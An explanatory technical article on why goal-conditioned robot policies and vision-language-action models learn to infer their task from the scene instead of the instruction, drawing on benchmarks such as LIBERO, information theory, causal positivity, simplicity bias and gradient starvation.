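# Why policies learn to read their task from the scene instead of the goal input

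## What is a goal input, and when does the scene make it redundant?

A goal-conditioned policy is a learned controller that takes an observation of its surroundings and a goal input, which specifies what to do there. The standard example is a robot arm that follows typed instructions. Engineers train most such arms on recordings of people performing tasks. In many collections of recordings, the surroundings alone show which task the person is performing, so the instruction is redundant. A policy can then score well without using the instruction, and it may keep doing the familiar task when someone asks for a different one.

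The word "policy" comes from reinforcement learning and means a function, usually a neural network, that maps what an agent observes to what it does next. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, Kadam and Parsa (2026) write a language-conditioned policy as π(A | o), where A is a short sequence of future actions and o combines the camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint readings. This notation is convenient for engineering, but it doesn't separate the instruction from the other observations, which matters for this problem. Writing the policy as π(a | s, g) is clearer. The goal input g is the part of the input meant to specify the task, and the scene s is everything else the policy observes, including the layout, objects, background and camera view.

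A goal input can be a sentence, a task number or a picture of the desired result. Kadam and Parsa also mention a recent robot that takes corrections from its user in the middle of a task, and another that takes images of intermediate states to reach. But a full sentence may be no more useful to a policy than a number. In *LIBERO*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) trained the same learner with four encodings of the goal. Three came from language models that had read the whole task description, and one came from a bare string such as "Task 5". Performance did not differ significantly. They suggest that the sentence encodings functioned as bags of words, which were good enough to tell one task from another. The comparison covers only ten tasks and the small networks of 2023, but it suggests that a policy can succeed with English instructions while using little of what they say.

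Most of the policies at issue learn by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control while a computer logs the images, the goal and every motor command. Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, treats the log as ordinary supervised learning. The network receives the recorded scene and goal and has to predict the action the expert took, so training minimises the average over all recorded steps of

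L( π(s, g), a )

where L is a penalty that grows as the prediction departs from the expert's action a. In multi-task training one network learns from the pooled recordings of many tasks, and the goal input is supposed to keep them apart. The loss, however, scores only the predicted action. If s alone is enough to get a right, a network that disregards g pays no penalty for it.

### A kettle and a cup

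Suppose a robot is trained on two scenes. In the kettle scene, a kettle stands on a hob and the instruction is always "lift the kettle". In the cup scene, a cup stands on a table and the instruction is always "lift the cup". The robot learns to do both tasks reliably. Then somebody puts the cup on the hob next to the kettle and types "lift the cup". What does the robot do?

The training data don't determine which object the robot will lift. A rule that matches the noun to an object fits every recorded step and leads to the cup. The rule "take the kettle if there is one, otherwise the cup" fits the same steps and leads to the kettle. So does a rule that responds to the hob and ignores the objects. Lifting the cup would not prove much about whether the robot uses the instruction, because a robot with the rule "take the cup if there is one" does that whatever anyone types. The experimenter has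 to ask for each object in turn, in the same scene, and see whether the behaviour changes.

Redundancy is how well the scene predicts the goal input in the training data. It is complete for this robot because each scene occurs with only one goal. A conditioning shortcut is a learned rule, such as the hob rule, for choosing the task from something other than the intended goal input. If the collectors had also recorded a few episodes with both objects on the hob and the instruction "lift the cup", redundancy would be high but no longer complete. Each of those episodes would be a disambiguating example, one in which the scene's usual task and the given goal require different actions.

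Whether the goal input is redundant depends on the training data, not on the scene alone. Someone who finds a kettle and a cup on a hob can't tell which one to lift unless they have watched the recordings. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that many robot datasets repeatedly pair a scene with a single target object or task, so the kettle robot is a simplified example but not a greatly exaggerated one.

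To find out how much a scene reveals about the task, researchers train a goal-blind policy, which uses the same data and network but receives no goal input. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this with a small policy of 49 million parameters by replacing the instruction with a learned constant. The study also trained a classifier to identify the task from the policy's visual features, and scored it on the first frame of each episode because in later frames the arm's movement can also reveal the task. The classifier is useful because a goal-blind policy can fail from poor execution as well as from lacking information about the task. On one set of tasks, the classifier identified every task from the features of a variant that did receive the instruction, but that variant completed only 37% of them.

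A conflict test examines the trained policy instead of the data. It keeps the scene fixed and gives the policy a goal other than the scene's usual one. The goal must be valid, meaning that the robot could carry it out in that scene. Jiang and colleagues keep the objects and the robot's starting position the same but name a different target that is in view and within reach. For both the new target and the old one, they record whether the robot commits to an approach and whether it finishes the job. The approach matters because an ordinary success rate counts both a fumbled grasp of the right object and a clean grasp of the wrong one as failures. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, test for the same thing in simulation by checking every task's success condition after each episode, which shows which task the robot completed.

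Replacing the instruction with gibberish is a different experiment from replacing it with an instruction for another task, though reports often present the two together. A robot that receives an unrelated sentence has no alternative task to perform, so continuing with the usual one is hardly an error. Such trials can show whether the words affect behaviour, but not whether they select the task.

### Not needed, not used, not understood

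"The robot doesn't follow instructions" can mean any of three things.

The goal is *not needed* when the scene is enough to predict the expert's actions. This is a property of the data, so it holds for every policy trained on those recordings, however well the policy performs. Researchers can test for it with a policy that never receives the goal or a classifier that sees only the first frame.

Whether the goal is *not used* depends on how a particular policy behaves, which a conflict test measures. A policy uses the goal only if the goal determines which task it attempts. A policy can be sensitive to language without using the goal in this sense. Jiang and colleagues found policies that succeeded less often when given random sentences but still reached for the old object when the instruction named a new one.

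Behaviour alone cannot establish that a policy has *not understood* its goal, because that is a claim about what the network has extracted from the words. Researchers commonly test it with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a given fact from the network's internal activations. In the same policies, the probes accurately recovered the newly named object. Whether that amounts to understanding is debatable, but it rules out the simplest explanation, that information about the name never reaches the activations.

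The usual mistake is to infer one of these from another. A goal that was not needed in training may still have some influence, as Xie and Alanwar found for one of the two families of robot policy they tested. And a policy that fails a conflict test may still have encoded the instruction correctly. The remedy depends on the cause. A better language encoder might help if the policy is not encoding the instruction, but if the training data never required the instruction, the obvious place to start is the data.

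### The models and the benchmarks

Much of the recent evidence concerns vision-language-action models, or VLAs. To build a VLA, engineers take a vision-language model, a network pretrained on images and text from the web, and fine-tune it on robot demonstrations until it produces actions. The term was introduced with RT-2, which output motor commands as text tokens. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) lists two other approaches, which are attaching a separate action module that reads the network's internal states and keeping the vision-language model as a planner that directs a lower-level policy. Most recent VLAs have between three and seven billion parameters, by Kadam and Parsa's count. Engineers hope that knowledge from the web carries over, so that the robot doesn't have to learn from scratch what a kettle is. However, attaching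 an untrained action module can damage the model's semantic knowledge. *Lost in Reconstruction* (2026) observes that in many existing VLAs language serves primarily to convey the goal. The instruction therefore adds little when the scene already determines the task.

Researchers test VLAs mostly in simulation, especially on LIBERO, the benchmark Liu and colleagues used to compare encodings. They built it to study lifelong learning, or how well a robot carries knowledge from one task to the next, and not to test instruction following. It has 130 tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. The program that generates the tasks starts with an instruction and then chooses a scene layout to match, which links the scene to the instruction. Each task consists of a distribution of starting states and a success condition that the simulator checks. A policy can therefore tell two tasks apart by looking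 at the scene if their starting states differ, but not if they start from the same state and differ only in the success condition.

The benchmark's suites, or groups of tasks, differ in exactly this respect. Current studies mostly use four suites of ten tasks each.

| Suite | What the tasks share | What differs between them | Does the starting scene reveal the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | Objects and their positions | The goal | No |
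| LIBERO-Object | The kind of action: pick up one object and place it | The target, and the arrangement of objects around it | Yes, through the arrangement |
| LIBERO-Spatial | The goal: a bowl on a plate | The initial placement | Yes, through the placement |
| LIBERO-Long | Greater length | A mixture of objects, layouts and goals | For the most part |

The entries for Object and Spatial hold only for a policy that has trained on those suites. A new policy would need the instruction, because any of the six objects in an Object scene could be the target, and the two bowls in a Spatial scene differ only in position. The instruction becomes redundant because each layout goes with one task throughout training, and the standard evaluation draws on the same layouts. The goal-blind experiment of Chen, Yang and colleagues supports this. On LIBERO-Goal, the classifier without language identified the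 task from the first frame 8.6% of the time, about chance for ten tasks. Removing the instruction severely reduced success on that suite, but lowered it by no more than 11.2 percentage points on any other.

Papers usually report LIBERO results as an average over the four suites. This average is weak evidence of instruction following, because three quarters of it comes from tasks that a policy can largely infer from the layout. The suites also differ in what a change of instruction can show. LIBERO-Object is well suited to conflict tests, because the alternatives are in plain view and each scene has a single usual task. In LIBERO-Goal the scene has no usual task to conflict with, so a new instruction asks for another of the ten tasks the policy has practised in that scene. Following instructions on LIBERO-Goal shows that a policy can use language when the scene does not identify the task.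 In LIBERO-Spatial the tasks end the same way, so checking the final state cannot show which instruction the robot followed.

*RoboTwin 2.0* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulated benchmark of 50 tasks for two-armed robots, with a clean setting and a randomised one. The randomised setting varies the clutter, background textures, lighting, table height and phrasing of the instruction, but none of this makes the goal ambiguous. When the program adds extra objects to the table, it leaves out any that resemble the task's own, which gives scenes the paper describes as "diverse yet unambiguous". The paper's benchmark runs also fine-tune the larger models on one task at a time, so those models don't need the goal input to identify the task.

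Later users train one policy on all 50 tasks together, so the policy has to determine which task to do. It can almost always do so from the scene alone. In the study by Chen, Yang and colleagues, the classifier without language identified the task from the first frame in 99.96% of clean episodes and 99.92% of randomised ones, and task success rose slightly when they removed the instruction. Randomising a scene's appearance makes a policy more robust to changes in lighting or furniture, but the scene still identifies the task unless the data include a second task in the same scene.

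## Why can training not teach a policy to use a goal that the scene already reveals?

On three of the four LIBERO suites, the starting scene largely reveals the task, so a policy can reach a low loss without using the instruction. Information theory makes this argument precise and extends it to datasets where the scene often but not always predicts the goal.

### What a goal is worth in bits

In the training recordings, S is the scene, G is the goal and A is the expert's action. The entropy H(G) measures how uncertain the goal is. If there are two equally common goals, H(G) is one bit, the information in one yes-or-no answer. The conditional entropy H(G | S) is the average uncertainty about the goal that remains after seeing the scene. If each scene occurs with only one goal, H(G | S) is zero.

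Suppose the policy assigns a probability to each possible action and pays a penalty of −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the action the expert took. This penalty is the log loss. A policy that gave the expert's action a probability of one half pays one bit, and a policy that was certain of it pays nothing. The lowest average loss that any policy can reach equals the uncertainty its inputs leave about the action, a standard result that *On Experiments* (2025) derives within a general theory of statistical experiments. This minimum is H(A | S) for a goal-blind policy and H(A | S, G) for a policy that also receives the goal. The most that the goal can lower the best achievable loss is therefore

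I(A; G | S) = H(A | S) − H(A | S, G)

This difference is the conditional mutual information between action and goal, given the scene. According to *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (2014), it is the only measure, up to a constant factor, of how much an extra input helps prediction that processing the data cannot increase.

Mutual information is symmetric. The same quantity is therefore also how much the action reveals about the goal to someone who already knows the scene:

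I(A; G | S) = H(G | S) − H(G | A, S) ≤ H(G | S)

The action can't remove more uncertainty about the goal than the scene leaves, which is H(G | S). When the scene fixes the goal, H(G | S) is zero and the goal input adds no information. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this bound to explain why robot policies neglect instructions, then proposes a training objective based on a Bayesian decomposition of the policy.

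Many robot policies don't minimise log loss. π0 and π0.5, two VLAs from Physical Intelligence, use flow matching, in which the network learns to turn random noise into a short stretch of movement. But the choice of loss makes no difference when redundancy is complete, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes*. For any policy, they construct a copy that ignores the instruction it receives, substitutes the one that goes with the scene in the training data, and then acts as the original would. On the training data, the substitute always matches the real instruction, so the two policies produce the same outputs and have the same loss. The proof depends on which scenes and goals occur together, not on the number of recordings, so more data of the same kind can't help.

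### Four rules that fit the same recordings

Suppose both the kettle and the cup are within reach at the hob and at the table, so the robot could lift either one in either place. The collectors still ask only for the kettle at the hob and only for the cup at the table. The recordings therefore contain only two of the four combinations of scene and goal, and these equal losses don't determine what the policy does in the other two.

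| Rule | Hob, "lift the kettle" (recorded) | Table, "lift the cup" (recorded) | Hob, "lift the cup" (never recorded) | Table, "lift the kettle" (never recorded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the goal | Kettle | Cup | Cup | Kettle |
| Follow the scene | Kettle | Cup | Kettle | Cup |
| Always the kettle when scene and goal disagree | Kettle | Cup | Kettle | Kettle |
| Always the cup when scene and goal disagree | Kettle | Cup | Cup | Cup |

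A deterministic rule assigns one object to each combination, so there are 16 possible rules. The recordings exclude 12 of them. The other four make no errors in training and differ only on combinations that nobody recorded, so in statistical terms the data do not identify the rule. A thousand more recordings of someone lifting the kettle at the hob would not exclude any of the four.

Recording only one of the missing combinations of scene and goal does not ensure that the policy learns to use the goal. If the collectors add "lift the cup" at the hob, two rules still fit the data. The policy could follow the goal, or it could lift the cup whenever the scene and goal disagree. A robot that learned the second rule would follow instructions at the hob but lift the cup at the table whatever the instruction.

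Training on these recordings can't teach the policy to follow the goal, in the sense that the loss never favours doing so, but the policy may end up following it anyway. Lian and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the bound, that the vanishing information theoretically prevents a model from learning any dependence on the instruction beyond what the scene captures. The table doesn't support this. A policy that follows the goal depends entirely on the instruction, and it fits the recordings as well as the others do. Its conditional mutual information is also zero on the training data, because the instruction never varies within a scene there. The dependence shows only when someone asks for the cup at the hob.

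Real robot arms also have more than two options. A robot asked for the cup at the hob might reach for the spot on the table where the cup stood during training. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) describes such a policy as an instruction-keyed lookup, which picks the nearest familiar instruction and replays the kind of movement that went with it. The lookup fits the training data because the instruction identifies the task in these datasets, as does the scene outside LIBERO-Goal. A policy that changes its behaviour when the words change may therefore still fail to find the object they refer to.

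### When the scene is right 95% of the time

Many datasets contain some exceptions. Suppose the two goals are equally common and the scene predicts the right one 95% of the time. The remaining uncertainty is

H(G | S) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits

so the goal can lower the best achievable loss by at most about 0.29 bits, compared with 1 bit if the scene revealed nothing. It is worth that much only at a step where the expert's action depends fully on the goal. If the scene is right 90% of the time the ceiling is 0.47 bits, and at 99% it is 0.08.

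The ceiling on the goal's value falls more slowly than the share of exceptions. Exceptions make up 5% of this dataset, but the goal keeps 29% of its full value because a goal-blind policy that assigns 95% probability to the usual task incurs a loss of 4.3 bits on each exception. Other losses, such as squared error, penalize confident mistakes less. With the two actions coded as −1 and +1, the best goal-blind policy has an average squared error of 0.19, compared with 1 when the scene reveals nothing.

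If the exceptions occur in both scenes, the recordings cover all four combinations of scene and goal, and following the goal is the only rule without errors. A policy would therefore have to use the goal to minimize its loss. But the scene alone removes 0.71 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty, so a policy can make most of its progress before it needs the goal. *CAST* (2025), which describes a method for adding alternative instructions to robot data, assumes that a model attends to language when language adds information about the action. That is a reasonable expectation, but the bound only measures how much a policy could gain from using the goal, and doesn't guarantee that training will achieve that gain.

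The difference in loss between a goal-blind policy and a full one roughly measures how much the goal helps. Lian and colleagues trained both on BridgeData V2 and Fractal, two varied collections of real-robot recordings, and reported action losses of 0.13 without the instruction and 0.08 with it. They call these losses comparable and interpret them as evidence of a visual shortcut. The goal-blind policy does fit the data fairly well, but removing the instruction raised the loss by roughly 60%, so the instruction looks substantially but not completely redundant in these collections. The figures are flow-matching losses and don't convert into bits.

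One proposed remedy also implicitly depends on a gap of this kind. *APT* (2026) first trains a policy on vision alone and then adds language. It argues that ignoring the language would leave the loss at the vision-only level, and since the loss can fall further, the gradient pushes the network to use the words. This works where the scene leaves the goal uncertain. But if the scene fully reveals the goal, a fully trained vision-only policy has already reached the lowest possible loss, and the words can't lower it.

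### The goal matters where the paths branch

So far the calculation has treated each task as one decision, but a robot makes hundreds of small ones. In *InfoBot*, Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019) give the example of a T-shaped maze in which the agent starts at the foot and the goal lies at one end of the crossbar. The right move is the same for both goals all the way up the stem, so the agent doesn't need to know which goal it has until it reaches the junction. They call such a place a decision state. Once the agent has turned, its position shows which way to continue.

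The position of a robot's arm has the same effect. Once the gripper has moved a little way towards the kettle, the image reveals which object the expert was reaching for, and the policy can predict the next movement without the goal input. H(G | S) is then close to zero, even if the opening scene revealed nothing about the goal. For a policy that remembers what it has seen and done, the total information the goal input can add over an episode can't exceed the uncertainty about the goal at the first frame, because every action that depends on the goal also reveals something about it. In the 95% example, the goal input can add at most 0.29 bits over an episode of 100 steps, or an average of about 0.003 bits per step.

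Li and colleagues tested this with two LIBERO-Spatial tasks that share a layout, which is unusual for that suite. One bowl is on a stove and an identical one is on a cabinet, and the instruction specifies which to fetch. The experimenters changed the instruction while the arm was moving. Together, π0 and π0.5 followed all 80 changes made at the first step, 29 of 80 at step 10, and 2 of 80 at step 15. The gripper typically closed on a bowl between steps 37 and 51, so the policies had almost stopped responding to new instructions long before they grasped anything.

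The timing matches when the scene becomes informative. Li and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the task from visual features that the policies computed with an empty instruction. The two tasks looked the same at the first step, but by step 10 the probe was right 96% of the time for π0 and 100% for π0.5.

π0.5 stopped responding to each part of the instruction at about the time the arm's approach revealed it, which was early for the object and late for the destination. A policy that stopped responding to language after a fixed number of steps would produce similar results on the bowls, but LIBERO-Goal separates the two explanations because some of its tasks share an object and differ only in where it should go. When the new instruction named a different object, π0.5 followed 12 of 48 changes at step 20. When the instruction kept the bowl and changed the destination, π0.5 followed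 all 16 changes at step 20, all 16 at step 40 and 14 of 16 at step 60. Destination changes began to fail at step 80, when the arm was already carrying the bowl towards the old destination.

As further evidence, the researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on 596 simulated episodes. In 477 of them the instruction changed partway through, so the arm's position no longer determined the task. When the instruction changed after the scene had begun to reveal the task but before the grasp, π0.5 followed the new instruction 87.5% of the time, up from 1.2% before fine-tuning. The network was therefore able to learn what it had originally failed to do. All of this evidence comes from simulation and from two closely related models.

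Dong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Language Matter?*, also found uneven sensitivity to language, using a different method. They translated the LIBERO instructions into nine languages and compared a policy's internal states under the English and translated versions, step by step. The differences clustered at certain steps, which were largely the same across languages for a given task. At those steps, the predicted action was also more sensitive to small changes in the words, relative to its sensitivity to the image. In a sample of 100 failures, 53 first went irrecoverably wrong on the way to the target and 18 at the grasp.

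These results fit the branching account but are weaker evidence for it. Reaching comes first in most tasks, so a count of earliest errors is biased towards it, and a translated instruction makes the same request in unfamiliar words. The contrast between suites is more informative. OpenVLA-OFT, another VLA, succeeded on 97.9% of LIBERO-Goal episodes in English but only 6.4% to 15.2% in the other languages. On LIBERO-Object, where the layout identifies the task, it still succeeded on 73.2% to 97.8%.

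### The same empty cells in causal inference

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate the effect of a treatment from patient records. If every patient with a certain set of characteristics received the drug, the records can't show what would have happened to such patients without it. The condition that excludes this is positivity, or overlap. As Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, define it, each treatment must have a probability above zero for every combination of relevant characteristics that occurs in the population. With the goal in the place of the treatment, the scene in the place of the patient's characteristics and the expert's action as the outcome, the condition becomes

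P(G = g | S = s) > 0

for every scene s that occurs and every goal g that is valid in it. Complete redundancy violates this in any scene that has more than one valid goal.

The hob and the words "lift the cup" must appear together in the data, because positivity concerns treatments and characteristics jointly, as *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) stresses. The same paper notes that adjusting for more characteristics can make positivity harder to satisfy. A second camera or a longer memory can therefore make the problem worse for a robot. Each gives the policy another way to predict the goal, so the ceiling H(G | S) can only fall or stay the same.

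The difficulty is that the data contain no demonstrations of some goals in some scenes, such as "lift the cup" at the hob. This is separate from hidden confounding, in which something unrecorded influences both the goal and the expert's action. A lemma in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) states that once we know all the direct causes of a variable, the conditional probability of an outcome equals the causal effect of setting that variable. If the collectors choose the goal by looking only at the scene, and the policy sees the same scene, there is no hidden confounder. The frequencies of the expert's actions would then give the effect of each goal, but they can't be calculated for a goal that was never demonstrated in that scene.

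Zivich and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a cell may be empty, using an example in which all 15 patients in one group received the treatment. Such patients may never go untreated, in which case the effect is not identifiable, however large the sample. Or 1% of them may go untreated and the sample missed them by chance, which a larger sample would eventually fix. The records look the same either way, so one has to know how they were generated. Likewise, a robot protocol that always pairs the hob with the kettle will never produce the missing case, but one that occasionally draws another goal at random eventually will. Nearly empty cells are also a problem, because the estimate then depends on a few cases with very large weights. *A framework for causal inference* (2020) groups violations and near violations together as a lack of adequate positivity, which describes the 95% dataset.

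An analyst can still fill an empty cell by assuming a statistical model, but the answer depends on the assumption. Zivich and colleagues show that even a small change in the model can matter. On their table, a random forest (a flexible machine-learning method) gives estimates close to those of a simple regression if each final group must contain at least ten patients. If the minimum is five, it can estimate a probability of zero, which makes the calculation fail. *Active and Passive Causal Inference Learning* (2023) adds that generalising to missing cases may work when they lie between observed cases, but is much harder when they lie beyond the observed range. An unseen pairing of a familiar sentence with a familiar scene could be either kind, depending on how the network represents the two.

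A policy's behavior on combinations of scene and goal that are missing from the training data depends on its architecture, its pretraining and the way gradient descent adjusts it, and the results vary. When the instruction changed too late in the experiment with the two bowls, π0.5 completed the old task in 71.9% of trials and neither task in 26.9%, while π0 split about evenly between these outcomes. Both policies completed the old task almost every time when the instruction stayed the same, so the new instruction still had some effect. In LIBERO-Object, the layout fully determines the task in training. When the instruction changed at the first step from the alphabet soup to the salad dressing, π0.5 fetched the dressing in 10 of 10 trials, but after the reverse change it fetched the soup in only 1 of 10. Both outcomes are compatible with training, because the loss is the same whether or not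 the policy uses the goal. To explain why policies so often ignore the goal, Li and colleagues add a separate premise, that deep networks prefer the simplest sufficient cue (simplicity bias), but their proof neither uses nor supports it.

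## Why do networks rely on the scene when either cue would do?

When the scene fully reveals the task, a policy that follows the goal and one that ignores it have the same loss, so which one the network learns depends on the training procedure. Gradient descent starts from small random weights and changes them in small steps, in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The network therefore comes to rely first on a cue that lowers the loss quickly, and once the loss is low, little gradient remains for learning to use the others. Researchers have studied this process under several names, including simplicity bias, gradient starvation and modality competition.

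### A linear model with two cues

Suppose the right action y is +1 for lifting the kettle and −1 for lifting the cup. The scene cue has the value 3y and the goal cue has the value y. Each one reveals the action, but the scene cue is three times as large. A linear model multiplies each cue by a weight and adds the results:

output = w_scene · 3y + w_goal · y

The output is exactly right whenever 3w_scene + w_goal = 1. The solution w_scene = 1/3, w_goal = 0 uses only the scene, the solution w_scene = 0, w_goal = 1 uses only the goal, and infinitely many others use both.

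With squared error, the loss is (1 − 3w_scene − w_goal)², and its gradient always points along (3, 1), so each step moves the scene weight three times as far as the goal weight. If both weights start at zero, training stops when they reach 0.3 and 0.1. The scene then supplies 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 of the output and the goal supplies 0.1. The scene contributes nine times as much because its cue is three times as large and also gets three times the weight.

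In a conflict test, the hob scene gives +3 and the instruction "lift the cup" gives −1. The output is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the model lifts the kettle. The matching instruction would have given 1.0, so the goal does affect the output, but too weakly to change the action.

The scene dominates here only because its cue is larger. If the two cues were equal in size, each would supply half of the output and they would cancel in a conflict. If the goal cue were three times as large as the scene cue, it would outweigh the scene by the same 0.8. Repeating a cue has the same effect as enlarging it. If nine separate inputs each carry the scene cue at the value y, all ten weights end at 0.1 and the scene again supplies 0.9 of the output.

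*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses a linear model of this kind to explain why robot policies rely more on images than on instructions. Large robot datasets combine sub-datasets from different laboratories, each with its own camera views and tasks. An appendix assumes squared error, weights that start at zero and inputs centred on their averages, so the first gradient for each input's weight is −2 times that input's covariance with the action. Moving the sub-datasets t times as far apart along one input multiplies that gradient by about t. This gives the 3:1 first step in the two-cue example.

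The sub-datasets of Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes, differ more in their image features than in their instruction features. Xing and colleagues hypothesise that this is why policies trained on the collection follow the images rather than the instructions. For example, three of these policies picked up a Coke can when told to put a spoon on a towel.

The appendix gives only the first training step, not the final weights. In the example, the 3:1 ratio lasts to the end of training because one cue is an exact multiple of the other. If the cues sometimes disagree, later gradients depend on the remaining errors. The distances are also hard to compare because they come from different pretrained encoders for images and text, and a policy can rescale both in its own layers.

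### Simplicity bias

Cues can differ in how hard they are to compute as well as in size. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures the simplicity of a feature by its decision boundary, the line that separates one class from the other. A feature is simpler if its boundary needs fewer straight pieces to reach the best accuracy the feature allows. The boundary needs one piece if all the positive examples lie on one side of zero and all the negatives on the other, and four if positives and negatives occupy five alternating bands.

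Their theorem concerns data in which one coordinate separates the classes with a single cut, a second separates them in three bands, and the rest are noise. Either of the first two coordinates is enough to classify an example. The network has one hidden layer of k ReLU units, which keep positive values and set negative ones to zero. After a constant number of training steps, the weights on the single-cut coordinate are close to 2/√k in size, while those on the banded coordinate have barely moved from their random starting values. The network still classifies new examples almost perfectly, so you can't tell from its accuracy that it has missed a feature.

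To see which features larger networks used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the examples, which breaks its link to the label. They then measured the networks' AUC, a ranking score where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Shuffling the simplest feature reduced the AUC of fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks to 0.5, while shuffling all the complex features together left it at 1.0. The same held for a fully connected network given 249 complex features and one simple one. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy with them once the researchers removed the simple one.

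An image experiment comes closer to the robot's situation. The researchers joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy from the digits alone, and shuffling the photographs had no effect on their predictions. When trained only on the photographs, one of these networks told cars from trucks 95.4% of the time.

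The bias can persist even when it lowers accuracy. In another experiment, the simple feature could predict at most 95% of labels, while each complex feature predicted all of them. The networks still relied on the simple one. They reached between 98% and 99.9% accuracy on the training data but about 95% on new data, presumably because they had memorised many of the exceptions. In a robot dataset where the scene indicates the right task 95% of the time, gradient descent might likewise reduce the training loss without using the goal.

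All of these datasets are artificial. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier demonstrations used semi-synthetic data because the field had no general, rigorous definition of a feature. They define one and rigorously establish the bias, but only for networks with one hidden layer. Nobody can count the linear pieces in a feature such as "there is a hob in the picture", so applying the result to robot scenes relies on an analogy.

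### Gradient starvation

Simplicity bias describes which feature the network ends up using. Gradient starvation is an account of why it doesn't go on to learn the others. The standard loss for classification is cross-entropy, the log loss of the previous section. For a two-way choice it can be written as

loss = log(1 + e^(−m))

where m, the margin, is the output multiplied by the correct label y. In the two-cue example, m = 3w_scene + w_goal. A gradient step moves the weights along (3, 1), multiplied by 1/(1 + e^m), which is the probability the model still gives to the wrong action. This factor starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the model becomes confident.

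When the weights reach 1.2 and 0.4, the margin is 4, of which the scene supplies 3.6, and the factor is 0.018. With the same goal weight and no scene cue, the factor would be 0.40. The scene has therefore cut the goal's gradient by a factor of 22, even though the goal still predicts just as well. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so both weights keep growing slowly, but their ratio stays at 3:1 and the scene keeps supplying 90% of the output. A goal cue that needed several layers of processing would do even worse, since most of the gradient could be gone before the network had learned to extract it.

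The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which showed in a simplified model that frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues define it more generally in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). One feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens for two overlapping features of unequal strength, in a two-class problem with cross-entropy loss and a penalty on large weights.

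The two-cue example shows the same effect. Suppose the loss includes a penalty of 0.05 times the sum of the squared weights, so that training has a definite end point. The goal weight ends at 1.63 if there is no scene cue, 1.06 if the scene cue is the same size as the goal cue, and 0.34 if it is three times as large.

The theorem doesn't cover this example. It applies to extremely wide networks, which behave like linear functions of their parameters, and it assumes that each feature dominates in different examples, with a small overlap. When the cues are completely redundant, they always occur together, so the proof's method would count them as one feature pointing along (3, 1).

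Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two crescents of points. When the crescents interlocked, the network used both the horizontal and the vertical coordinates. But when they were shifted slightly, so that a straight line could separate them with a margin of only 0.1, the network ignored the vertical coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not change this.

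They also tried to reverse the effect with spectral decoupling, which penalises large outputs instead of large weights, so a network gains less by becoming more confident in one feature. They tested it on handwritten digits whose colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of training images but in 10% of test images. An ordinary network scored 23.7% on the test, and spectral decoupling raised this to 68.4%. The highest possible score was 75%, because a quarter of the labels were wrong. On photographs of faces, accuracy for blond men, who made up 0.85% of the training data, rose from 40.4% to 83.2%.

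These gains support starvation as a cause, though the researchers tuned the digit experiment with access to the test conditions and used four tuned settings for the faces. The training images also included some whose colour and label disagreed. The method can do less when the cues always agree. In the two-cue example, a loss that depends only on the output always moves the weights along the direction (3, 1), so penalising the output leaves the scene's share at 0.9.

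Many VLAs, including π0, learn continuous movements with a form of squared error, to which the theorem doesn't apply. But the basic effect occurs with squared error as well as cross-entropy. Learning from the scene removes the error that would have trained the goal weight, so that weight stops at 0.1 instead of reaching 1, as it would if the goal were the only cue.

Starvation can also be useful. Pezeshki and colleagues note that learning only the dominant feature may keep a network from overfitting to weaker ones, provided the dominant feature remains reliable. For example, a robot that only ever makes tea at the same hob can do so just as well if it ignores the word "kettle".

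### How available a feature is, and how well it predicts

Size, repetition and ease of computation all affect which cue a network uses. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) groups these factors under the term availability, which covers whatever makes a network more likely to use a feature than its statistical value justifies. The paper contrasts availability with predictivity, which is how often the feature alone gives the right label. When the scene and the goal are completely redundant, they are equally predictive, so any preference between them must come from availability.

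The researchers generated data from two hidden features and controlled how often each was right and how available it was to the network. They made a feature more available by amplifying it, or less available by passing it through layers of a random network. They then compared each trained network's use of the features with that of the statistically optimal classifier. When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks preferred the amplified one. When one feature was right only 85% of the time but was 64 times as strong, the networks relied on it more than the optimal classifier did, and deeper networks relied on it even more.

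The same thing happened in images of a circle and a square, where each shape's colour carried one of the two features. An image network relied more on the larger shape, even when it was the poorer predictor. In more natural images of birds on land or water, shrinking the background or removing its colour made a network better at recognising birds in the wrong setting. Networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, depended similarly on the background.

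Hermann and colleagues also analyse very wide networks with one hidden layer. They find that a ReLU network is always biased towards the more available of two equally predictive features, but prove that a linear network has no availability bias. This seems to contradict the two-cue example, in which a linear model drew 90% of its output from the larger cue.

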